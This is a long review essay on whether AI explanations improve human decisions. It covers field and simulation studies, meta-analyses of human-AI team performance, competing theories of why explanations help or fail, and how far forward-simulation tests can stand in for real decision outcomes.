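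Suppose 100 of 10,000 boards are defective. If workers performed as they did in the experiment, heatmaps would help them catch 11 more defects and avoid more than 400 false alarms. The gain in defects caught would probably be smaller, because people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare. Workers might also stop examining the heatmaps after months of seeing mostly good boards, which a 35-minute test can't reveal.

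Written cases leave out even more of a doctor's work. A doctor treating sepsis can watch how the patient responds and change the dose an hour later, whereas Nagendran and colleagues' participants had to decide from a fixed description. Simulations can restore some of what is missing. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes one in which doctors examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. They then prescribed treatment for six simulated patients, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Researchers could never deliberately give unsafe advice about real patients, so simulation may be the most realistic way to test how doctors respond to it.

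A study can involve real patients and still provide no evidence about explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared an AI with dermatologists on patients at several German hospitals. It didn't test explanations or the AI's effect on the dermatologists' decisions.

Researchers have also watched specialists use explanations and asked them about it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports such a study of radiologists who used scans to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the AI had combined these into an overall stage. Another type followed clinical reasoning and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort. Designers can learn from details like these which errors an explanation leaves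 hidden, but not whether the radiologists would have staged the cancers less accurately without the explanation.

The eight most reliable studies in the 2026 review of medical imaging include prospective deployments, so some AI systems with explanations have reached clinics. But none of the experiments described here followed people through months of routine use, so they don't show whether the gains last.

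Observing a system in daily use could show how often people open the explanations, how often they overrule the AI and whether they do either less over time. Without a control group, it can't show what effect the explanations had. If diagnoses improved after a hospital introduced an AI that explains its predictions, the cause might be the predictions themselves, new staff or a change in the patients. The improvement could also be hard to measure, because doctors who dismiss a shadow on an X-ray may never order the scan that would prove them wrong. Similarly, a factory may retest the boards its workers reject but not the ones they approve.

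A hospital or factory could solve much of this by running an experiment during its normal work. It would give everyone the AI's recommendation, show the explanation for a random half of the cases, and later check a random sample of all the decisions, including those nobody had questioned.

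## What the pooled results of many experiments show

The experiments described so far often gave conflicting results on what explanations add to an AI's recommendation, and many were too small to detect a modest gain. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled the results of nine articles on explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

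### Putting different experiments on one scale

A ten-point difference on an easy test may mean less than a five-point difference on a hard one, so all three analyses convert results to standardized mean differences. A standardized mean difference is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary within a group. If people with explanations get 74% of decisions right on average, people without them get 73%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardized mean difference is 0.1.

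Multiplying by the standard deviation converts the result back to percentage points. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare AI advice with and without explanations, the standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 12 points. The conversions below assume 10 points, so a difference of 0.5 means 5 points.

The measure gives the same gain a smaller value when people answer fewer questions, because their scores vary more. Suppose everyone has a 75% chance of getting each question right. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 14 points on a ten-question test and 6 points on a 50-question test. A three-point gain would then count as 0.22 on the shorter test and 0.49 on the longer one. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some of their experiments tested people on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15, and that their method doesn't correct for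 this.

### About one point more than the recommendation alone

| Analysis | Comparison | Standardized difference | 95% interval | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI vs no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | +6 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI vs AI-only | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | +1 |
| Haag | Explained AI vs no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | +5 |
| Haag | Explained AI vs AI-only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | +1 |
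| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI vs person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | +6 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI vs the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2 |

The two analyses of explanations agree closely. People who receive AI recommendations with explanations do clearly better than people without AI, but most of that gain seems to come from the recommendation. In Haag's analysis, the explanation adds 0.9 percentage points, or about one more correct decision in 110. Schemmer and colleagues' estimate is almost the same, but only Haag's is statistically significant because Haag had more data, with 7,706 participants in this comparison.

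These figures cover decisions. Haag excluded 15 articles in which people predicted what a model would output, so good results in forward simulation can't have raised the average. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of help, because practice with one could affect their results with another.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, people could achieve a gain this small by accepting two more of every 100 recommendations at random. The pooled figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether people got better at telling the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues checked each of their nine articles for this improvement and found evidence of it in only one, Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food.

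### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems included unclear random assignment and removing participants after assignment. In studies at low risk, explanations added 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14), or about half a point, compared with the AI's recommendation alone. In studies at high risk, they added 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45), or almost three points.

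For the studies in between, the gain was 0.11. Haag calls this significant, but the published interval appears to run from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant.

The true benefit may therefore be even smaller than 0.09. However, only four studies were at high risk of bias, and they may have used tasks on which explanations help more. When Haag compared explained AI with no AI, the low-risk studies instead had a larger average gain than the studies with some concerns (0.62 compared with 0.37), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

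Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Many articles didn't report standard deviations, so Schemmer and colleagues read them off charts. Their most favourable result for explanations comes from van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, where people were right 73% of the time with examples and 65% without. This counts as a very large effect of 1.36 (0.40 to 2.32). Their least favourable result comes from Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, where people scored 60.0% with rules and 63.9% without, an effect of −0.55 (−0.95 to −0.15).

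Both intervals exclude zero, but neither original article reported a significant difference. The original tests may have been stricter, or the standard deviations taken from the charts may be too small, which would make these two experiments look more conclusive and the literature more divided than they are. Haag reused some of Schemmer and colleagues' statistics, so any errors in them could have carried over.

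For the experiment with plates of food, Schemmer and colleagues counted people rather than the individual answers counted in the original test. The six-point gain from explanations then becomes an effect size of 0.50, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.02, so it is no longer quite significant.

### No clear winner among kinds of explanation

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation with the AI's recommendation alone. Scores or highlights for the important features added 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples added 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27), and counterfactuals made a difference of −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21).

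Only the first result, for feature scores, is significant, but this doesn't show that they work best. The other two estimates are much less precise, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. The counterfactual group also includes rules, so if one type helped and the other did harm, the average could hide both effects.

Müller (2025) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps, also called saliency maps, in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. The maps sometimes helped people perform better, but often made no difference or made them perform worse. As in Haag's analysis, the method used to produce the explanation mattered surprisingly little.

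Müller's review includes both tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, and tasks about the image itself. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, but usually only when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, they usually helped only when the AI was right. A designer who saw people use heatmaps to spot a model's errors in a task about the AI could therefore overestimate how much they help in tasks about the image. This comparison is mostly between different studies, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave the same heatmaps to people doing both kinds of task.

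### Worse than the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

The estimated gain over people working alone may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which people improved with AI. They found no such signs in the comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

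The average also combines two opposite results. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was more accurate, the team fell short of it by 0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
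|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the person and AI together scored four points below the better of the two alone. On birds, they scored nine points above, so the average of 2.5 points above is far from both results. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) concluded from 44 articles on experts that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone when both perform at similar, high levels.

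Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone when they chose an answer or gave a number (−0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, −0.09 to 0.48). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that apparent gain is uncertain.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how the team performed compared with the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might shift their attention to other topics, such as how people and AI divide the work. But their test of explanations is weaker than Haag's, which compared people with and without explanations in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared all results with explanations to all those without, and many of these came from different experiments with different tasks and AIs. If researchers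 tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, this comparison could hide a benefit.

### Whether people need to learn if they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed Vaccaro and colleagues' data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that people can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether their decisions were right. But the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. Participants saw the correct answers during the main task in only ten of the 74 articles.

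The next table compares the team with the better partner, with results split by whether people got explanations and feedback. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

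Among experiments with explanations, those that gave feedback had results 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94), or about six points. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

The idea is plausible, and the method might even understate the effect of feedback, because most articles report only the average over all decisions, including early ones made before people have had time to learn. In three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned over time to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful information to learn from.

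However, the analysis mainly shows that feedback is associated with better results in experiments that use explanations. To show that explanations help people who get feedback, it would have to compare the two figures in the left-hand column, 0.30 and −0.02. Their intervals overlap heavily, and Berger and colleagues don't report a test of the difference.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which included feedback, people who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. That result raises the average for explanations with feedback, but people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence did just as well. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback and found no benefit from explanations. Both experiments randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, so they test the effect of explanations more directly than a comparison between articles does.

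None of the 74 articles varied feedback within an experiment, so the ones that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, also matched the AI's accuracy to their participants'. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments, the results pointed in the same direction, but ten articles are too few to separate many possible causes. The amount of data is also unclear, because the main text reports ten articles and 98 results with feedback, while a table in the supplement lists 11 articles and 137 results.

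An experiment could answer the question by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. The answer would matter most in work where people soon learn the outcome, such as fraud review, and least in work where mistakes often go undiscovered, such as reading X-rays.

### Different baselines and different tasks

The analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted a recommendation with a confidence score as AI help without an explanation. So the people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment who saw only the recommendation and its confidence received an explanation by Schemmer and colleagues' definition but not by Haag's.

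Suppose a confidence score and an explanation would each raise accuracy by three points, but having both would raise it no further than having one. Adding the explanation to a bare recommendation would then raise accuracy by three points, while adding it to a recommendation with a confidence score would not raise it at all. The average of the two effects, 1.5 points, would mislead a designer in either situation. Haag acknowledges that mixing the baselines may have affected the estimate, but separating them would have left fewer experiments for each comparison.

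Haag also misdescribes Bansal and colleagues' experiment, crediting explanations with an improvement over AI-only help that the experiment did not find. This error shouldn't affect the pooled figure, which Haag calculated from the participants' scores.

The effect of explanations also varies from task to task. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, or from about six points worse to seven points better than AI-only help. In Haag's larger collection, five unusual results among the 68 comparisons caused most of the variation. Removing them hardly changed the average (0.10).

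Explanations seem to suit some tasks better than others. In three of Haag's 27 articles, people used an AI to judge whether mushrooms were edible, and explanations improved their decisions each time. In another article, people decided whether to invest in borrowers, and explanations sometimes led them to rely too much on wrong predictions and do worse. The factory experiment with heatmaps, where the gain was much larger than average, isn't in Haag's collection. An average gain of one point is a reasonable starting guess for a new task, but the benefit could be large where people can easily check the explanation.

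The averages are least useful for explanations written by language models. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, before most experiments on such explanations. Haag included articles up to 2024 but analyzed only feature scores, similar examples, counterfactuals and rules.

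## Theories of why explanations fail to improve decisions

Explanations raise people's accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, but they helped factory workers far more. Researchers have three main theories of why the benefit varies. People may skip explanations that take too much effort to use. An explanation may not let them check whether the answer is right. Or it may point to information they have already used. Each theory can also explain why results on forward simulation don't always carry over to decisions.

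### The effort of using an explanation

Forward simulation requires people to study the explanation so they can predict the AI's output, but they can skip it when making a decision. An explanation might therefore help with prediction but go unused in decisions. If so, getting people to pay attention to the explanation should make results on the two tasks more similar, as seems to have happened when participants in the food study thought aloud.

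*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier explanations didn't, because when the question is about a text, reading the AI's written reasons takes about as much effort as reading the text itself.

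They tested this with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. On 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, they accepted wrong advice about as often with the highlighted path as without it. On 50-by-50 mazes, the path reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also improved accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit on the 25-by-25 mazes too, and their account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be for an explanation to help.

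In the second study, a new group got the AI's path as a written list of moves, such as left and up. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as much as people who got no explanation. Both formats contained the same steps, so the difference probably came from how hard each was to follow. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had assigned people to the two formats at random instead of recruiting the second group later.

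A third study made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each had only about three chances to accept one, so the true rate could still be several percent.

Larger bonuses also reduced overreliance in the fourth study, where 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance therefore seems to be partly a choice, and experiments that pay a flat fee may exaggerate it.

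Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think harder without changing the explanations. They suspected that people form a general impression of when to follow an AI and rarely examine each explanation. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI was right on three quarters of the meals.

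The researchers tried three ways of forcing people to think. In the decide-first design, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

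| Design | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced thinking (three designs combined) | 57% | 27% | 48% |

People who had to think caught more of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. This group also found the system more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong.

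The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking. It also can't show that people used the explanations more, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation. Participants may instead have thought harder about the food.

People can neglect explanations even when they make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Most also saw an explanation, presented as highlights, a bar chart or text. Those participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases.

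The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of them did not follow it. This figure probably overstates how often people neglect explanations, because the instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants spent only about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

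More time on an explanation did not clearly lead to better decisions. People spent longest on text explanations, which also made them most likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among people with no experience of AI, text readers switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. These results suggest that attention alone isn't enough to improve decisions, but the analysis was exploratory, and the extra time may not reflect extra thought because text takes longer to read than a chart.

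### Whether a person can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper compares mazes to NP-complete problems, a class of computing problems whose solutions seem slow to find but are quick to check. The AI searches for a solution and the person checks it, so she has to solve only the cases the AI gets wrong.

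Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and solves the other 90% herself, which raises her accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

Most explanations in experiments describe how the AI reached its answer but don't let people check whether the answer is right. Highlighted praise in a film review may show why an AI called the review positive, but a person would have to read the rest to find out whether the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to check an AI's answer about where Einstein was born.

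An explanation can also show that an AI's answer rests on a bad reason, as when an AI that looks for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps much, because the reasons behind an AI's mistakes often look plausible and a bad reason sometimes leads to a right answer. They also point out that a person who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the case.

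This account explains the mismatch between forward simulation and decisions differently. Knowing how an AI works may help people predict its output but may not help them judge whether the output is right, even if they study the explanation closely.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the pair did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

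The match may look closer than it is, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations people could verify. Judges who hadn't seen the results would provide a better test. Fok and Weld also classified the written reasons for law-school questions as impossible to verify, yet ChatGPT-5's reasons later helped people considerably on the same kind of question. Whether people can check an explanation evidently doesn't depend only on the kind of task.

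People who can check an answer may still not do so. Most people accepted GPT-4o's wrong answers even when the explanations, like the one about Brazil, contradicted those answers. Checking therefore has to be easy enough that people do it, so the effort account also applies here.

For many decisions, no explanation could let people fully verify the AI's recommendation, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Two loan applicants with identical records may get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of overreliance, a lender who follows the AI both times relies on it correctly once and overrelies once, although she couldn't have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge her by whether she followed the AI when it was more likely than she was to be right.

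Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply that an explanation can improve decisions without letting anyone verify the answer. For example, a summary of a model's accuracy can't show whether a particular answer is right, but a low figure may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. The AI's confidence seems to have worked this way for the beer reviews, helping people decide which answers to check even though it couldn't verify them.

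The reply shows that verification isn't necessary in principle, but the experiments that Fok and Weld list suggest that ordinary highlights and feature scores seldom help people who can't use them to check the answer.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman base their own account on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They imagine an ideal reasoner who sees the input, knows how likely each outcome is for every possible input, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. An explanation is worthless to this reasoner, for the following reasons:

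1. The AI computes its prediction from the input, and a program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction.
2. A reasoner who has the input and the prediction, and knows how the program works, can therefore work out the explanation without seeing it.
3. Seeing it doesn't change the reasoner's estimate of how likely each outcome is.
4. With the same estimates, the reasoner chooses the same action and gets the same result.

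If *x* is the input, *ŷ* the prediction, *z* the explanation and *s* the true outcome, the third step says that

P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

The prediction is worthless too if the reasoner has every input that the AI used. The random sampling in some methods, including LIME, doesn't change the conclusion, because random noise contains no information about the outcome. The argument fails if the AI used a fact that the reasoner can't see, since the explanation might reveal it.

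Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* calls such explanations a "garbling" of the input, meaning a processed version that may lose information but can't add any. They can still be useful to people, who are not ideal reasoners, but only by helping them get more out of the input than they would by themselves. For example, a person might misread the input and find the explanation easier to use, or might judge the probabilities correctly but fail to choose the best action consistently.

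The account also suggests why an explanation can work in one task and fail in another. The visible formula for apartment prices gave people all the information they needed to predict the model's price, but much less about whether that price was right.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 50 with steady incomes and 50 with irregular ones. In the steady group 45 would repay a loan, and in the irregular group 15 would. The lender earns a point each time she approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

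The theoretic value is the difference between an ideal reasoner's score with the input and without it. A reasoner who can't see incomes should approve everyone, which scores 60. One who can see them should approve the steady group and refuse the other group, which scores 45 + 35 = 80, so the theoretic value is 20 points. This value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation.

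The potential complementary value is how much the input could still improve the decisions people make without the explanation. Suppose the lender approves 40 steady applicants and 20 irregular ones, and her choices within each group are no better than random. She scores 37 in the steady group and 27 in the irregular one, for a total of 64. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions could not improve on them, so the potential complementary value is 80 − 64 = 16 points.

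The behavioral value is how much the explanation changes people's actual score, which only an experiment can measure. Suppose an explanation that highlights income leads the lender to approve 45 steady applicants and 10 irregular ones. Her score is now 41 + 31 = 72, so the behavioral value is eight points, half of the possible gain.

The lender could already see every applicant's income, so the explanation gave her no new facts. It helped because she had been giving income too little weight. But an AI that recommends approving exactly the steady group would score 80, and she can't score higher. If an AI already uses all the useful information in the input and the person knows nothing more, no explanation can make the two perform better together than the AI does alone. The lender could score above 80 if she knew something the AI didn't, such as which applicants were about to start a new job.

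Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated these values for two earlier experiments. When people judged fake hotel reviews without explanations, their decisions contained little information about which were fake, so they had much to gain. Explanations that highlighted words raised accuracy by ten percentage points. For beer and book reviews, most explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 percentage points.

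These results fit the account, but the researchers already knew them when they did the calculation. Random highlights also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by seven points, even though they couldn't reliably point people to useful words. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people becoming more willing to follow an accurate AI.

### Mathematical limits on a person and an AI

Other researchers study when a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone, leaving out explanations. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider rules that combine the two partners' answers based on how confident each partner is, such as always taking the more confident answer. They assume that each partner's evidence follows a bell curve and that confidence reflects the strength of that evidence.

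The results depend on the error correlation, which is 0 if the partners' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on four cases, so someone who settled every disagreement correctly would get 96 right. If the correlation is 0.8, both are wrong on about 17 cases, and that person would get about 83 right.

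Guo, Wu and Yiu go further and claim that above a certain correlation, no rule of this kind can beat the better partner. They put this threshold at 0.8 for two partners who are each right 80% of the time. That number isn't reliable, because their formula applies to partners who do little better than guessing. At 80% accuracy, the full version of the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Their proof outline also shows confidence becoming useless only as the correlation approaches 1.

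The data support the general idea better than the exact threshold. In 4,000 pairings, the researchers combined the answers of people and AIs that had classified the same images. The combined answers beat the better partner's by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the error correlation was below the predicted threshold. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

This limit doesn't apply when a person reads an explanation and arrives at a new answer. Ferrario and colleagues note that when there are more than two options, a person and an AI may settle on one that neither had proposed. An explanation could therefore help by showing who is right in a disagreement or by leading the person to a better answer than either had proposed.

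Campagner and colleagues assume much less. For yes-or-no questions, they need only the numbers of right and wrong answers before and after the advice. Their most general result also covers people who change an answer that the AI agreed with.

In one of their examples, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. When the doctors and the AI first agreed, the doctors overturned 16 correct answers and only ten wrong ones, a net loss of six. When they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 45 times and wrong nine times, a net gain of 36 over the AI. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 38 times and wrong five times, a net gain of 33 over their first answers. Both gains were larger than the loss of six, so the final answers were more accurate than both the AI's and the doctors' first answers.

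This condition is exact, but it is a way of counting results, so it can't predict whether an explanation will help. Campagner and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which implies that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracy can't generally beat both partners. The person has to judge in each case which partner to believe, and an explanation is useful if it improves that judgment.

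### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The success of highlighted paths in large mazes fits all three accounts. The paths were easy to follow, let people check the answer, and helped them use information already in the maze. Researchers would have to vary these features one at a time to test the accounts separately.

Researchers could test the effort and checkability accounts by paying people to answer a question about each explanation before making a decision. When people can't use an explanation to check the AI's answer, as with highlighted words in a review, closer reading should help them catch more of the AI's errors if the effort account is right, but not if the checkability account is. Spillner and colleagues' results lean towards the checkability account, since the text that held people's attention longest also misled many of them.

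Fok and Weld suggest an experiment using a maze with three exits, where the AI says which exit has the shortest path from the start. Highlighting the path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, while highlighting the paths to all three would let people compare them. Fok and Weld predict that only the three paths will help people working with the AI do better than either would alone. If explanations help by being easy to read, the single path should do better. The experiment wouldn't count against Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, which is about the effort of checking the answer, because the three paths would also reduce that effort.

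Researchers could test the information account by warning people that the AI is often wrong on a certain kind of case, without giving them a way to check its answers. If the warning improved decisions, people could benefit without verifying answers. Researchers could also use one style of explanation on several tasks, after measuring how much the input for each task could still improve people's unaided decisions. The information account predicts larger gains on tasks where the input could improve decisions more, even if the explanations are equally easy to read and check.

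If lack of effort causes the mismatch between forward simulation and decisions, the mismatch should disappear when people have to study the explanation in both tasks. If it remains, a more likely cause is that the explanation contains information about the AI's output but little about the right answer.

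## How far simplified human tests can be trusted

Designers need to know how often forward simulation results fail to match decisions, whatever the cause. A simplified test that picks the better explanation nine times out of ten is still useful. Researchers can check how reliable a test is by comparing its results for many explanations with the decisions people make using those explanations.

### Why two explanations are not enough

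Simplified tests need to be checked for predictive validity, which is how well their results forecast the outcome that matters. A direct check would score perhaps ten kinds of explanation on both forward simulation and actual decisions, then compare the two rankings.

Comparing only two explanations can't show whether a proxy task predicts decisions. A proxy unrelated to decisions would still pick the better explanation half the time, so a single success proves little. If a good proxy picks the better explanation 80% of the time, it fails in 20% of comparisons, while an unrelated proxy fails in 50%. A reversal like the one in Buçinca and colleagues' trust ratings is therefore only 2.5 times as likely with an unrelated proxy as with a good one, which makes a single failure weak evidence too.

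A proxy is less likely to match the decision results by chance when there are more comparisons. A proxy that does no better than guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of picking the better explanation in all five of five separate comparisons, and a 1 in 24 chance of putting four explanations in the right order. With ten explanations, the correlation between proxy scores and decision scores would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

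The decision scores also have to be precise. Suppose the true average scores for two explanations differ by one percentage point, 100 people try each, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The better explanation will score higher only 76% of the time, so even a perfect proxy would seem wrong in about one comparison in four. A validity study should therefore include explanations that differ a lot, including some bad ones.

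Such a study is affordable with lay participants. Testing ten explanations on two tasks, with 100 people for each combination, would require 2,000 people, not many more than the 1,626 in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

The closest study so far is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight versions of SHAP. SHAP calculates how much a feature contributed by estimating what the model's output would have been without it. The versions differ in what they put in the feature's place, such as zero, its average value or values from other cases. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with or without one of these explanations.

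None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, though several made people more confident. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation, but chance would produce about the same spread, so there was no real ranking for a proxy to predict. People were most accurate with the version they found clearest, but across all eight, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a correlation of about 0.4 between clarity and accuracy, well short of the 0.71 needed for significance.

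Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that computed properties of an explanation, such as how few features it relies on, don't predict how useful it is. But they compared these properties with people's clarity and confidence ratings, not with the accuracy of people's decisions, so their test supports a narrower conclusion.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Waiting to see who has a stroke takes years, so a trial may measure blood pressure instead. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. They cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials rely mainly on one, depending on the field and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but they can leave the real benefit uncertain and provide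 too little information about harms.

In 1989, Prentice proposed a strict standard for a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the real outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. For explanations, let *Z* be the style of explanation, *S* a person's forward-simulation score and *T* the quality of their decisions. The condition is then

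P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Among people who predict the AI equally well, those who saw one explanation style should decide as well as those who saw another. In the food experiments, people predicted the AI equally well with both styles but caught more of its errors with one. Forward simulation therefore seems to fail this standard, at least for catching errors.

Many useful surrogates might also fail this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too little data to test it. A more practical approach is to combine many trials and check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome. The ten-explanation study would do the same, with explanations in place of treatments.

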